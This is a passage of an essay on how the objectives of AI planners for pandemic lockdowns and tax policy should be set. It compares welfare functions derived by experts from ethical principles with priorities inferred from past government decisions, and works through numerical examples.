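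*How long should the COVID-19 lockdown continue?* uses a model that specifically accounts for patients beyond hospital capacity. In that model, near-eradication and merely flattening the curve can both be optimal for the same valuation of work and life. Two governments with identical values could therefore behave very differently, which makes it hard to infer their values from their behaviour.

Loertscher and Muir accept much of this. They call the limit a normative choice and note that a society that found the deaths at full capacity unacceptable could set it at 80%. Their analysis then produces a trade-off between money and deaths, whereas other models start with one. Uncertainty adds another choice, which is how much extra lockdown to accept for greater confidence of staying under the limit. In one of their illustrations, a lockdown of severity 0.2 (on a scale from 0 to 1) is enough to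 stay under the limit if the share of infected people needing treatment is known to be 11%. If that share is uncertain, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, staying under the limit with 97.5% confidence requires a severity of about 0.3.

The Austin system contains two such judgements: the 95% assurance, and a rule that penalises a day in each stage ten times as heavily as a day in the stage below. One day in the strictest stage therefore carries the same penalty as 1,000 days in the loosest.

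The economists are right that a limit based on hospital capacity implies a price on life, but officials don't have to begin by stating that price. Yang and colleagues designed their system during a bitter national dispute over reopening, and found broad agreement on keeping hospitals from being overrun and keeping restrictions short. People could agree on these goals without agreeing on the value of a life. Officials could calculate and publish the implied price afterwards, so that people could still agree on the limit first and then learn what price it put on a life.

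### Beds, businesses and double counting

On one view, a social welfare function should contain only final ends, meaning things that matter in themselves, such as how long and how well people live. This would exclude ICU beds, since an empty bed is valuable because somebody may need it. The simulation would instead raise the death rate when beds run out, and the function would count the deaths.

Adding an ICU penalty to the welfare function can count deaths twice. The model by Glover and colleagues, for example, already includes the extra deaths that occur when demand for emergency beds exceeds supply. But in the simulation by Trott and colleagues, the death rate among infected people stays the same however full the hospitals are, so an ICU penalty would stand in for deaths that the model leaves out.

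In the three-policy example, suppose B's health index of 0.6 already reflects the deaths caused by its overcrowded wards. A penalty rate of 0.6 lowers B's total to 0.59, just below C's. The planner rejects B because those deaths count twice, in the health index and in the penalty.

There is still a case for including means, such as hospital capacity, in the welfare function. Overcrowding does harm that a count of COVID-19 deaths misses. Yang and colleagues point to disrupted cancer treatment in the UK and to the risks for hospital staff. They also chose admissions as their trigger because admissions give an earlier warning than deaths, which lag infection by weeks. The earlier warning is a reason to use admissions to decide when to act, but not necessarily to include them in the welfare function.

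Stand-ins can also fail to limit the harm they represent. *Beyond just “flattening the curve”* aims to minimise deaths by strictly avoiding ICU overload, which makes sense if overload causes most deaths. But in *Compositional cyber-physical epidemiology of COVID-19*, a simulated New Zealand that locked down whenever active infections reached ICU capacity, and reopened at half that level, still had an extremely high number of deaths and long periods in lockdown. It seems best to leave means such as ICU capacity out of the welfare function wherever the simulation can represent their effects, and otherwise to state exactly which harm each one stands for.

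Business survival raises the same problem, and the models here do less to address it. Loertscher and Muir warn that the firms workers returned to in May and June 2020 might not survive further lockdowns, which would turn a temporary shock into a long economic crisis. Their model can't represent this because economic output in it depends only on how much labour is available at the time, so the economy recovers as soon as the lockdown ends. The 2021 simulation has a similar gap, since no firm in it closes for good.

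A business-survival term could represent that lasting damage. But if the simulation already includes bankruptcies and the jobs they destroy, the term counts the lost jobs twice, which is a hidden change of weights. Suppose the survival index matched the economic index exactly, at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3. Giving it a weight of 0.2, with 0.4 each for health and the economy, would be the same as giving the economy 0.6. B would still win, by 0.66 to A's 0.62. If health and the economy kept splitting the remaining weight equally, A would win once the survival term's weight passed one third, even though the term added no information.

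The tradeoff between protecting businesses and preventing infections also depends on which tools the planner controls. When California announced its closures, the governor's office acknowledged the strain on small businesses and pointed to new grants and tax relief. A planner that can set only the level of restrictions cannot offer such aid, so it can protect businesses only by allowing more infections.

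### Who gains and who loses

Averages can hide large conflicts between groups. Glover and colleagues divide people into retirees, younger workers in essential jobs, and younger workers in jobs that a lockdown can close, such as restaurant work. Lockdowns mainly protect the old by slowing the virus, but they take income from the young. If the actual path of restrictions were replaced with the one a utilitarian planner would choose, the old would benefit about 40 times as much as the young.

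Taxes and transfers settle most of the conflict between the two kinds of worker, because those who keep their jobs can support those who lose them. The conflict between young and old is harder to settle, since retired people get most of the health benefit and pay none of the extra tax. The utilitarian planner compromises by closing about 30% of the nonessential sector in early 2020. If redistribution cost nothing, the planner would close more. How strict a lockdown should be therefore depends partly on the tax system, even when the welfare function stays the same.

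Mendoza, Rojas and colleagues (2020), in *A Macroeconomic Model of Healthcare Saturation, Inequality and the Output-Pandemia Tradeoff*, separate workers, who live on wages, from entrepreneurs, who also receive profits. In their model, a pandemic raises everyone's basic need for health goods, and more economic activity raises it further. Prices rise as the health system approaches saturation. Workers suffer most because they have less to spare, while entrepreneurs earn extra income from the health sector.

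In normal times, entrepreneurs' consumption above the subsistence level is 3.5 times that of workers. With no policy response, the ratio rises to 16.5 in the scenario matched to the fall in US output in spring 2020. A lockdown without extra transfers holds it to 9.5. The best policy combines the lockdown with extra transfers worth 10.9% of GDP and keeps the ratio at 3.5. Preventing the rise in inequality accounts for more than 90% of the welfare gain.

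That last figure should be read with caution, because wellbeing in this model falls without limit as a worker approaches subsistence, so protecting workers was bound to have a high value. The results also depend on how strongly activity raises the need for health goods, and Mendoza and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about this. But the study shows that a planner can care about inequality without a separate inequality term, because the planner's function adds up the wellbeing of individuals and the simulation records who is poor.

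Lockdown protects the poorer group in the model by Mendoza and colleagues because it keeps health goods affordable, but restaurant workers lose their income in the model by Glover and colleagues. The three-policy example assumes that the strictest policy is the worst for the poorest fifth. An inequality term could push a planner towards more or less restriction, depending on the economy being modelled.

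A hospital capacity limit can also create inequality. When Loertscher and Muir allow different rules for different people, the planner maximises output within that limit by confining the least productive people completely and leaving everyone else free. In their example, the people confined are the old.

To judge these effects, a planner needs data by group, because averages can mislead. LSE's *lives v livelihoods* (2020) gives the example of a policy that costs a poor person slightly less than $10,000 and lowers their risk of dying from COVID-19 by 0.1 percentage points. If analysts value every life at the population average of $10 million, the reduction in risk is worth $10,000 and the policy appears to benefit this person. The person might reasonably disagree, since losing that much income could be ruinous. Using each person's own willingness to pay would avoid this mistake but would value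 the lives of the rich more highly. LSE describes an alternative, a person-by-person social welfare function, which could also be prioritarian.

An AI planner needs to know how each measure changes infections and deaths in each group, as well as income. If poor people were more likely to catch the virus at work, policy A in the three-policy example could raise their incomes but also cause more of them to die.

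### Why inequality is hard to turn into rewards

Reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards from every step of a run. The simulation can account for deaths by subtracting each day's deaths from that day's reward. Inequality over a whole run can't be calculated by adding up daily values, because it depends on what each person has accumulated.

Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with a function that ranks people from worst off to best off and gives the worse off more weight. Suppose the weights are 0.7 for the worse off and 0.3 for the better off. Ann has accumulated 10 units of income and Bob 2, and the planner can give one more unit to either. Giving it to Bob scores 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.1, and giving it to Ann scores 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 11 = 4.7, so Bob should get it. If their accumulated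 incomes were swapped, Ann should get it. A planner that observes only current conditions can't distinguish these situations, and no fixed reward for helping Bob is right in both.

The remedy is to add the accumulated outcomes to the state, the information the planner sees before each decision. The reward for a step is then the change in the welfare score, as in the tax simulations. Ann and Bob's score starts at 4.4, so giving the unit to Bob earns 0.7 and giving it to Ann earns 0.3. Over a run, these changes add up to the final score minus the initial one, because the intermediate scores cancel. Siddique and colleagues prove that adding the accumulated outcomes restores the conditions that standard learning methods rely on.

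The same method should work for peak ICU use, since the planner needs the highest figure so far to determine whether today's occupancy sets a new peak. But this gives the planner more variables to track. Five income groups in each of 51 states would add 255 running totals, and the planner would need more training to learn how each one matters.

The argument has a gap when outcomes are random. Siddique and colleagues say the right objective is the welfare of people's average outcomes, but their remedy maximises the average welfare of the actual outcomes. Suppose a coin toss gives all of 10 units to either Ann or Bob. Each can expect 5, so the welfare of the averages is 5. But whichever way the coin lands, one of them gets nothing and welfare is 3. The remedy therefore aims at equality in each run, which is arguably the better goal for a pandemic a country goes through only once.

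Tests of the method so far use small artificial worlds, including a grid where an agent harvests four crops. Siddique and colleagues used the remedy to correct agents that had already learned to maximise the total harvest. With one learning algorithm, the correction raised the total reward from 700 to 804, but raised the most neglected crop's reward only from 0.01 to 0.03. An agent trained on the inequality-sensitive function from the start reached 52 on the most neglected crop, but its total was only 483. With two other algorithms, even training on that function from the start left the most neglected crop at or near zero.

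## The view that experts should derive the function from ethical principles

Many of the weights in the epidemic planners have little ethical argument behind them. The Austin system, for example, makes the penalty ten times larger at each successive stage. Welfare economists think a careful analyst can do better by stating ethical principles, working out which social welfare function they imply, and applying that function to everyone in the same way.

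The best argument for this view is that the function doesn't depend on whom researchers happen to ask. Survey answers may vary with the sample and the wording, and a minister's weights may change after an election, but the strength of a reason for helping the worst-off first doesn't depend on who hears it. Adler, Bradley and colleagues, in *Assessing the wellbeing impacts of the Covid-19 pandemic and three policy types*, add the practical reason that a lockdown may need the public's cooperation, and people are more likely to cooperate if they know what the policy is for and which value judgements it contains.

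### Harsanyi's argument for adding up wellbeing

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, points out that the early utilitarian Jeremy Bentham told people to add up the good and bad effects of an act on everyone, but never explained why addition was the right operation. The economist John Harsanyi offered an explanation in the 1950s. It concerns prospects, meaning options whose outcomes may be uncertain, and it makes three assumptions:

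- Each person's ranking of prospects, from better to worse for that person, obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. In other words, there are numbers for the outcomes, called utilities, such that a better prospect always has a higher average utility.
- The ranking of prospects from better to worse overall obeys the same axioms.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the ex ante Pareto principle ("ex ante" because it applies before anyone knows the outcome).

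It follows that, of two prospects, the one with the higher sum of expected utilities is always better overall, provided each person's utilities are on a suitable scale.

The earlier coin toss, in which either Ann or Bob gets all 10 units of utility, shows why. Suppose the alternative is that they get 5 units each for certain. Each has an expected utility of 5 either way, so by the Pareto principle the two options are equally good overall. By the second assumption, the toss is worth the average of its two possible outcomes. If Ann and Bob count equally, those outcomes are equally good, so each must be as good as 5 for both. Only the total therefore matters, however unequally Ann and Bob share it.

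The assumptions look modest. One is the Pareto principle, which *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* describes as an expression of ethical individualism because it gives no weight to the separate interests of a state or a culture.

Harsanyi also imagined an observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in society. Choosing between the earlier policies X (wellbeing of 10 and 2) and Y (5 and 5), this observer would expect 6 from X and 5 from Y, and so choose X. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment, but thought that people in this position would look only at the worst place they might end up in, which favours Y.

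AI researchers still cite the theorem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, use it to argue that a language model trained on people's choices should maximise their average utility, and show that the standard training method can fail to do so. In their example, 70% of users slightly prefer one option and 30% strongly dislike it. The standard method ranks the majority's option higher however strong the minority's dislike is. This supports the economists' case, because engineers who never chose a welfare function were using one anyway, and it almost ignored how strongly people felt.

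The replacement method cut disagreement with average preferences from 12% to 8% in a test on simulated users. But it assumes that tastes are spread symmetrically around the average, and it follows the majority in each comparison, so it would also get the 70–30 example wrong. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that Harsanyi's utilities apply to uncertain prospects, while theirs apply to definite outcomes.

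### Doubts about the theorem and the prioritarian alternative

Someone who values equality for its own sake will reject the Pareto principle, because the coin toss is certain to leave either Ann or Bob with nothing. The principle is also doubtful if the rankings are people's own preferences and those preferences rest on mistakes. If everyone wants to reopen restaurants because they underestimate the risk of infection, their agreement is a poor reason to reopen. Greaves reports a similar argument from the economists Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who hold that people's tastes deserve deference but their factual beliefs do not.

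Prioritarians, who give extra value to benefits for the worse off, use a function of the form

W = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ),

where g rises more and more slowly as wellbeing increases. If g is the square root, raising one person's wellbeing from 1 to 4 adds 1 to the score, while raising another's from 100 to 103 adds only 0.15. (For a fixed population, every p-mean with a finite p below 1 ranks policies in the same way as some function of this kind.)

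A prioritarian has to give up one of Harsanyi's assumptions. If the function scores actual outcomes, either result of the coin toss scores √10, or 3.16, while giving Ann and Bob 5 each for certain scores 4.47. The function then ranks the certain option higher even though both options are equally good for Ann and for Bob in advance, which violates the Pareto principle. If the function scores expected wellbeing instead, the toss also scores 4.47, which is higher than the score of either possible outcome and so violates expected utility theory. This second violation may be defensible, since tossing a coin seems fairer than handing everything to Ann.

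The choice between fair chances and fair results affects how resources are allocated. Hall and colleagues simulated an operator that shares four spare buses between a city and a suburb, and tries to help whichever area gains less from them. Plans based on expected benefits came close to equality in a typical week but left a large gap in a week when city demand was high every day. Plans that tracked actual benefits and compensated the area that had fallen behind greatly reduced the gap in both weeks. For a utilitarian, the two kinds of plan have the same objective.

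The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark made a different objection. Harsanyi's utilities represent how people rank prospects under risk, but the theorem does not show that they also measure wellbeing. Suppose everyone considers an even chance of living to 16 or 64 just as good as living to 36 for certain. Their utilities then fit the square root of years lived, because the square roots of 16 and 64 (4 and 8) average 6, the square root of 36. A utilitarian who adds up these utilities uses the same function as a prioritarian who chooses on ethical grounds to add up square roots of years lived.

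Greaves calls the dispute between utilitarians and prioritarians "a semantic storm in a teacup", arguing that "wellbeing" never had a precise enough meaning to settle which scale is right. That seems correct for an AI planner, because the formula leads to the same policies under either label. But the label affects what should make experts revise the formula. New data on people's attitudes to risk would be relevant to the utilitarian version, while revising the prioritarian version would require a new ethical argument.

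### Four ways to value lives in a pandemic

Adler and colleagues compare four tools that experts could use to weigh lives against economic costs:

- The value of a statistical life (VSL) comes from what people would pay for small reductions in risk. If someone would give up at most $1,000 a year to lower their annual risk of death by 0.1 percentage points, their VSL is $1 million. A typical US figure is about $10 million.
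- The value of a statistical life-year (VSLY) is the average VSL divided by average remaining life expectancy. In the United States it is a little over $300,000.
- Quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) also take account of health, so a year in poor health might count as 0.7 of a healthy one.
- Social welfare analysis applies a person-by-person social welfare function to people's income, health and lifespan under each policy.

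Suppose a hospital can save either one person aged 30, who would live 50 more years, or three people aged 75, who would each live 10 more. For the QALY row, suppose the younger person's health would average 0.9 and the older people's 0.7.

| Tool | One person aged 30 | Three people aged 75 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSL of $10 million | $10 million | $30 million | The three |
| VSLY of $300,000 | $15 million | $9 million | The one |
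| QALYs | 45 | 21 | The one |
| Prioritarian, square root of lifetime years | 3.47 | 1.68 | The one |

A fixed value per life favours the three, and counting years favours the one by 50 to 30. In the prioritarian row, the younger person's lifetime rises from 30 years to 80, which adds √80 − √30, or 3.47. Each older person's rises from 75 to 85, which adds 0.56, or 1.68 for all three. The function favours the younger person by about 2.1 to 1, a wider margin than counting years gives, because someone who dies at 30 has had much less life.

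This result depends on counting whole lives. If the function took the square root of remaining years, the younger person would score √50, or 7.07, and the three older people together would score 3 × √10, or 9.49. The hospital would then save the three. Two prioritarians who agree on the square root could make opposite choices if they disagree about which years to count.

QALYs are known to disadvantage people with disabilities. If the 30-year-old had a lifelong disability that lowered the quality score to 0.5, and the older patients scored 0.9, saving the 30-year-old would gain 25 QALYs and saving the three older patients would gain 27, so the hospital would save the three. Adler and colleagues would keep the quality adjustment but give extra value to gains for people who are worse off. If the hospital compared gains in the square root of lifetime QALYs, it would again save the 30-year-old,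 by 2.45 to 1.59.

That doesn't remove the problem entirely. If two 30-year-olds have the same life expectancy, but one is in full health and the other has this disability, saving the disabled person counts half as much under plain QALYs, 71% as much under the square root, and equally under a logarithm. An expert who thinks disability should make no difference here has a reason to prefer the logarithm.

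Adler and colleagues prefer social welfare analysis to the other tools for two reasons. Unlike individual VSLs, it can reflect each person's age and income without favouring the rich. It also requires the analyst to state how much priority the worse off receive, whereas cost-benefit analysis adds up dollar values and largely ignores who gains and who loses.

In their own epidemic model, the best plan depended heavily on how lives were valued. With a value of a statistical life of 150 times GDP per person, the best plan was to suppress the virus early. With a life-year worth three times GDP per person, it was better to let the virus spread for a while first, because most victims were old. With a life-year worth only GDP per person, acting late became the best plan despite a "staggering death toll".

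In this model, giving priority to the worse off put more weight on health, since people who die early are among the worst off, but also on the lockdown's cost to the poor. In the version that Adler and colleagues illustrate, a benefit to someone half as rich counts four times as much. Early suppression was best if the rich bore more of the cost, but if the poor bore a disproportionate share, acting late could be better than starting suppression midway through the outbreak.

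### What must be comparable between people

In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng writes that many modern economists reject comparisons of one person's wellbeing with another's, but argues that such comparisons are needed for questions of equality and distribution.

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the example of deciding which friend should get a spare concert ticket. Most people would ask who would enjoy it most. They could easily get the answer wrong, but an uncertain judgement can still be meaningful. Harsanyi accepts that it may be impossible to tell whether admirers of some obscure abstract art really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves, but few public decisions depend on cases like that.

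Different functions require different comparisons between people. An analyst must compare people's gains and losses to add up wellbeing, and compare their levels of wellbeing to find the worst-off person. The Nash function needs neither comparison because it multiplies people's gains over a benchmark, such as getting no service at all. Policies X and Y show what goes wrong when the scales are arbitrary. Suppose someone multiplies all of the second person's numbers by 10, as if switching from centimetres to millimetres.

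| Function | Must be comparable between people | Original scores for X and Y | Scores after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | Gains and losses | 12 and 10: X wins | 30 and 55: Y wins |
| Egalitarian minimum | Levels | 2 and 5: Y wins | 10 and 5: X wins |
| Nash product, benchmark of 0 | Neither | 20 and 25: Y wins | 200 and 250: Y wins |

The rescaling reverses the utilitarian and egalitarian choices, in opposite directions, but does not change the Nash choice. Hall and colleagues base a design procedure on this idea, which *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) had earlier applied to water and transport. The designer decides which comparisons the available information can support, which narrows the choice of function. If every household has the same solar panels and tariff, a grid operator can reasonably add up their losses.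 If households differ in how much they mind losing power, and the operator can't verify those differences, the Nash function is safer.

The procedure narrows the choice of function but does not always settle it. When both gains and levels are comparable, the designer may use any mixture of the utilitarian mean and the egalitarian minimum, (1 − γ) × mean + γ × minimum, with γ between 0 and 1. X scores 6 − 4γ and Y scores 5, so X is preferred only when γ is below 0.25. Two experts who accept all the same axioms and comparisons can therefore still disagree about X and Y if they choose different values of γ.

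Simulations can make comparing people's utilities look easier than it is. Harsanyi notes that this would pose no difficulty if everyone had the same utility function, as the workers in the AI Economist do. In one version of the LLM Economist, a language model uses each worker's biography to judge whether the worker is satisfied with the tax system. Dissatisfaction lowers utility by a fixed amount, so the simulation assumes that an unhappy teacher and an unhappy entrepreneur lose equally.

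### Objectives that researchers chose for tax planners

Researchers already write the objectives of AI tax planners, but they rarely derive them from principles in the way that welfare economists recommend.

With four workers, Zheng and colleagues' AI planner beat the Saez formula by 12% on the product of equality and productivity and by 8% on income-weighted utility. With ten workers, the gains were 8.6% and 2%. The researchers say the designer can choose any objective, but they say little about why anyone should choose these two.

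Surprisingly, the product of productivity and equality gives no weight to the richest worker's coins. Productivity is the total number of coins that the workers hold, and equality is 1 minus an adjusted version of the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. Their product is a weighted sum of the workers' coins, in which the kth poorest of N workers has a weight of 2(N − k)/(N − 1). With four workers, the weights are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0. If the workers hold 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins, the product is 66.7. If the richest gets another 10, productivity rises and equality falls, but the product is still 66.7.

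The product also leaves out labour. If everyone worked twice as long for slightly more money, the score could rise while every worker became worse off by the simulation's own measure of utility. This breaks the basic condition that an outcome better for everyone must rank higher.

Karten and colleagues' income-weighted objective can break the same condition. Suppose a worker responds to a tax by working less, and their pre-tax income falls from 100 to 50 and their utility from 10 to 8. The worker is worse off, but their contribution to the score, utility divided by pre-tax income, rises from 0.10 to 0.16. Pre-tax incomes stayed stable in the reported runs, so the planner doesn't seem to have exploited this. The planner's tax schedule scored 93% higher than the US federal one, and a schedule found by searching a grid of possible rates scored 114% higher than the federal one.

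In *TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), the planner is a language model that sets tax rates for 50 simulated households over 120 months without an explicit social welfare function. The researchers give it incomes, wealth, past tax rates and recent figures for productivity and equality, and ask for what it considers "best for society". They then score the results by multiplying equality by productivity. On that measure, the planner did better in the long run than the Saez formula, the US federal schedule or no tax.

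Wang and colleagues see an advantage in avoiding contentious welfare calculations. But the language model still has to trade equality against productivity, and nobody can directly see the rate it uses. Another model might use a different rate, although two others the researchers tried also did well on their measure.

These systems make a poor case for letting experts choose, but they aren't a fair test of the economists' proposal. Welfare economists recommend checking a function against stated principles, and that check would have exposed the problems with both formulas.

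### Expert disagreement and the lack of a mandate

An obvious objection to this view is that experts disagree. Harsanyi and Rawls drew opposite conclusions from nearly the same thought experiment, and official bodies differ too. Adler and colleagues report that Britain's health-technology agency values a QALY at $25,000 to $40,000, while a US institute suggests $100,000 to $150,000. A measure that costs $70,000 per QALY would therefore fail in Britain and pass in the US, and differences in national income explain only part of the gap. The choice of experts may thus determine the answer. Even if the experts all agreed, nobody elected them to decide how much a death at 75 matters.

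Defenders of the expert view can reply that principles, unlike intuitions, can be published and contested. The procedure in Hall and colleagues ends by reporting the chosen function, its parameters and the comparisons it relies on. Adler and colleagues released their epidemic model as a free spreadsheet in which anyone can change the assumptions. Zheng and colleagues call for inspectable code in any real application, and Karten and colleagues release their code and log every action for outside audit. Publishing a function lets people work out what it implies and object, which they could not do with an instruction to do whatever is best for society. For example, anyone can work out from the equality-times-productivity formula that the richest worker counts for nothing.

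Publication is still a poor substitute for a mandate. People can object, but no one has to respond, and readers who can't follow the algebra may not notice the parts they would object to.

The expert view might help to limit some of the problems with elections. When Karten and colleagues let three simulated workers vote on who would set taxes, two of them kept electing each other, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility. A rule fixed in advance that everyone counts equally would at least have made the third worker's utility part of the planner's objective. With 100 workers, though, the leadership changed almost every year, and elections sometimes produced better results than a fixed tax schedule. The voters were all language models, so the experiment is weak evidence about real electorates.

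Experts can justify rejecting a function more easily than selecting one. They can show that a formula gives a higher score when everyone is worse off, or that it adds up numbers with no common scale, and people with very different values could accept the correction. They have no comparable way to show that γ should be 0.2 rather than 0.3, or that a hospital should count whole lives rather than remaining years.

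## The view that those who govern should set the priorities

An elected government has a mandate that a panel of economists lacks. Voters chose it to make such trade-offs and can remove it if they dislike the results. On this view, the weight a pandemic planner gives to health is a political decision, like the size of the health budget, and those who must defend a lockdown in public should decide how much economic loss the lockdown is worth. A minister who will take the blame for the weight also has a good reason to find out what it implies.

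Some economists like the idea for a different reason. Lockwood and Weinzierl (2016), in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, note that economists who calculate the welfare effects of a policy are "asked to act as moral philosophers", which most of them would rather not do. If real policies already reflect a society's priorities, researchers can measure those priorities and use them instead of their own. Lockwood and Weinzierl add that long public argument over taxes may have produced priorities that deserve more weight than moral philosophers now give them, though they are far from certain.

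An electoral mandate doesn't settle which officials should decide. In the pandemic simulation, the federal government and 51 state governments, whose real counterparts all answer to voters, each have their own health weight, α. When the federal weight rose, the federal planner paid the states to close, so one government was changing the decisions of 51 others.

Officials also rarely think in terms of α or p, so someone has to translate their priorities into a function. Researchers have tried inferring the priorities from past decisions and letting officials choose from a short list of policies.

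### Inferring the health weight from the 2020 restrictions

To infer each government's default α, Trott and colleagues ran their simulation from 23 March to 31 December 2020 under three policies: the real restrictions, full opening and full closure. By definition, full opening scores H = 0 and E = 1, and full closure scores H = 1 and E = 0. The real restrictions gave a third point between these two.

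They then assumed that the best attainable combinations of health and economy lie on a curve of the form

E = (1 − H)^x.

This curve passes through both extremes for any positive x, and they chose the x that made it pass through the real outcome too. If a state reached H = 0.6 and E = 0.7, then 0.7 = 0.4^x, which gives x = 0.39.

The last step is to find the α at which the state could not have done better by moving along the curve. Its welfare is αH + (1 − α)(1 − H)^x. A small increase in H raises the first term at a rate of α and lowers the second at a rate of (1 − α)x(1 − H)^(x−1). At the best point the two rates are equal, so

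α/(1 − α) = x(1 − H)^(x−1).

In the example the right-hand side is 0.68, and α is 0.41. (The equation printed in the paper maximises welfare over α while holding the outcome fixed. Taken literally, it would set α to 0 for any state with E above H and to 1 for any state with H above E. The text around it describes the calculation given here.)

The calculation assumes that the government made no mistakes. Suppose that a better-run policy, perhaps one that closed restaurants earlier and reopened them sooner, would have reached E = 0.8 with the same H. A state that ran this policy would get an α of 0.33. The state that reached only 0.7 gets 0.41, because the method counts the wasted output as output the state chose to give up for health. The mistake has the same effect as a health multiplier m of 1.4. That is small next to the m of 4 that the researchers tested, but it reflects poor execution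 rather than anyone's values.

The method fails when the outcome is so bad that H and E add up to less than 1. If the state had reached H = 0.6 and E = 0.3, for example, the formula would give an α of about 0.50 and welfare of 0.45, but full opening and full closure would each score about 0.50 at that α. The curve bends the other way in such cases, so the formula picks out its worst point, and no α makes the real outcome optimal.

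The study's main result is also hard to reconcile with the assumption. If the real outcome had been the best available under the inferred weights, no planner could have improved on it. Yet the learned policies raised federal welfare by 4.7%, and smaller federal payments account for only part of that gain.

Trott and colleagues acknowledge these limits, saying that it is very hard to know the mathematical form of a real government's objective and that real actors may not behave optimally, for example because they give too much weight to recent events. They inferred α to make the comparison with real policy easier. This is a reasonable use because it lets researchers judge a government by something like its own standard. But they say that future users of such systems should specify their priorities first, not infer them afterward.

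### What a tax schedule implies about the value of a dollar

Economists have made this kind of inference for longer, and they call it the inverse optimum. They start with the actual tax schedule and look for the welfare weights that would "rationalize the status quo tax schedule as optimal" (Hendren 2020). Tax design usually goes in the other direction, from a social welfare function to the best tax schedule.

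The weight g on a person is the value of giving that person one more dollar, compared with spreading a dollar evenly over the whole population. If g is 0.5, the government is indifferent between giving the person a dollar and spreading 50 cents over everyone. For very high earners, the standard formula for the best tax rate reduces to

τ/(1 − τ) = (1 − g)/(a × e).

Here τ is the top marginal tax rate, and a (about 1.5 in the United States) describes how quickly the number of people falls as income rises at the very top. The elasticity e is the percentage by which taxable income rises when people get to keep 1% more of each extra dollar.

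Anyone who knows τ and e can solve for g. If the top rate is 42.5%, counting other taxes as well as the federal income tax, and e is 0.25, then g is 0.72. Economists usually assume that g is close to 0 for the richest people, because an extra dollar hardly changes their lives. With g = 0 and the same e, the best top rate would be about 73%. To justify 42.5% with g = 0, e would have to be 0.9, which is well above the usual estimates. Lockwood and Weinzierl take 0.72 and 0.9 from an earlier calculation by Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez.

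The inferred weight therefore depends heavily on what the government believed about e. The formula gives these weights for two tax rates, the second of them invented:

| Elasticity e | g at a top rate of 42.5% | g at a top rate of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.00 | −2.15 |

A negative weight would mean that the government was willing to give up revenue to make rich people poorer. The tax rate would be so high that cutting it would raise revenue, so the rich and everyone else could gain from a cut. It is easier to believe that a government underestimated the elasticity e than that it wanted this. Yet Lockwood and Weinzierl report negative weights for high earners in France in 1995 and in the United States in the early 1980s, unless the elasticity was small.

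They find that US tax rates on high earners from 1987 to 2010 were well below what the usual assumptions imply they should be. They conclude that at least one of three common beliefs must be wrong. Perhaps tax policy doesn't reflect what the public wants. Perhaps the public or its politicians think that taxes discourage work and other taxable activity much more than economists do. Or perhaps Americans place a high value on extra income for the rich.

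Opinion surveys point towards the first explanation. A large majority of Americans consistently say that high earners should pay more tax, and only a minority believe that officials care about the average citizen's concerns. But when Lockwood and Weinzierl ran their own survey, the answers seemed to depend on what information people received first. They think the existing data isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

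The inferred weights also changed over time. Before the tax reform of 1986, either the weights on high earners or the perceived harm from taxing them appeared to be much lower. Using weights from after the reform, Lockwood and Weinzierl estimate the welfare loss from unequal income growth between 1980 and 2010 at 4.3% of total growth. With weights from before the reform, the loss is about three times as large.

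This is a particular problem for the argument from mandate. If an election gives a government the authority to set priorities, it is strange to train a planner on the priorities of a government that voters have since replaced. Averaging over several governments would give steadier weights, but voters would not have chosen those weights in any election.

An inferred social welfare function may also reflect political power. In *The Welfare of Nations*, Le Grand, Ragot and Rodrigues (2025) assume that each group in society has its own view of how much the government should value everyone else. The social welfare function combines these views, weighting each group's view by its political power. They estimate the function from a country's public debt and its taxes on capital, consumption and labour. On this account, if a well-organised industry won a tax break by lobbying, the estimated function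 would place a high value on the industry's owners. A planner trained on that function would keep giving them tax breaks even after the lobbying stopped.

### Separating who benefits from who counts for more

A government may put one group first because it values that group more, or because the group would benefit more. Suppose a programme gives its only grant to Ann, who would gain 3 units of wellbeing from it, rather than to Bob, who would gain 1. That choice is consistent with valuing their wellbeing equally, and even with valuing Bob's twice as highly as Ann's.

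Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, developed a way to separate the two explanations and tested it on PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began paying cash to poor households in 1997. They write the value of enrolling a household as

household's weight × (value of its gains + a fixed value for taking part).

The first step is to estimate the gains. The government had randomly chosen 320 villages to start in 1998 and made another 186 wait until 2000, so the researchers could compare the two sets. They estimated the programme's effects on consumption, young children's sick days and older children's missed school days, and how these effects differed between kinds of household. The second step is to find the weights that best explain how the programme's poverty score ranked 7,767 households.

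PROGRESA's score ranked indigenous households well above otherwise similar ones, but indigenous households also gained much more from the money. After accounting for this, Björkegren and colleagues found that the implied weight on them was roughly a sixth lower than on others. A programme that weighted all households equally would have ranked indigenous households even higher.

That finding depends partly on how the analysis measures gains in consumption. The main analysis uses the logarithm of consumption, so the same percentage gain counts equally at any income. When the researchers measured consumption in plain pesos, the implied weight on indigenous households was higher than the weight on other households, though the difference was much smaller than the ranking alone would suggest. The method therefore gives good evidence against strong favouritism towards indigenous households, but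 weaker evidence that the programme gave them less weight.

The method must also assume that some characteristics affect how much a household gains but not how much weight officials give that household. For PROGRESA, these included the number of men aged 55 or over. If officials did care about these characteristics, that concern could wrongly appear in the results as a concern about consumption or health.

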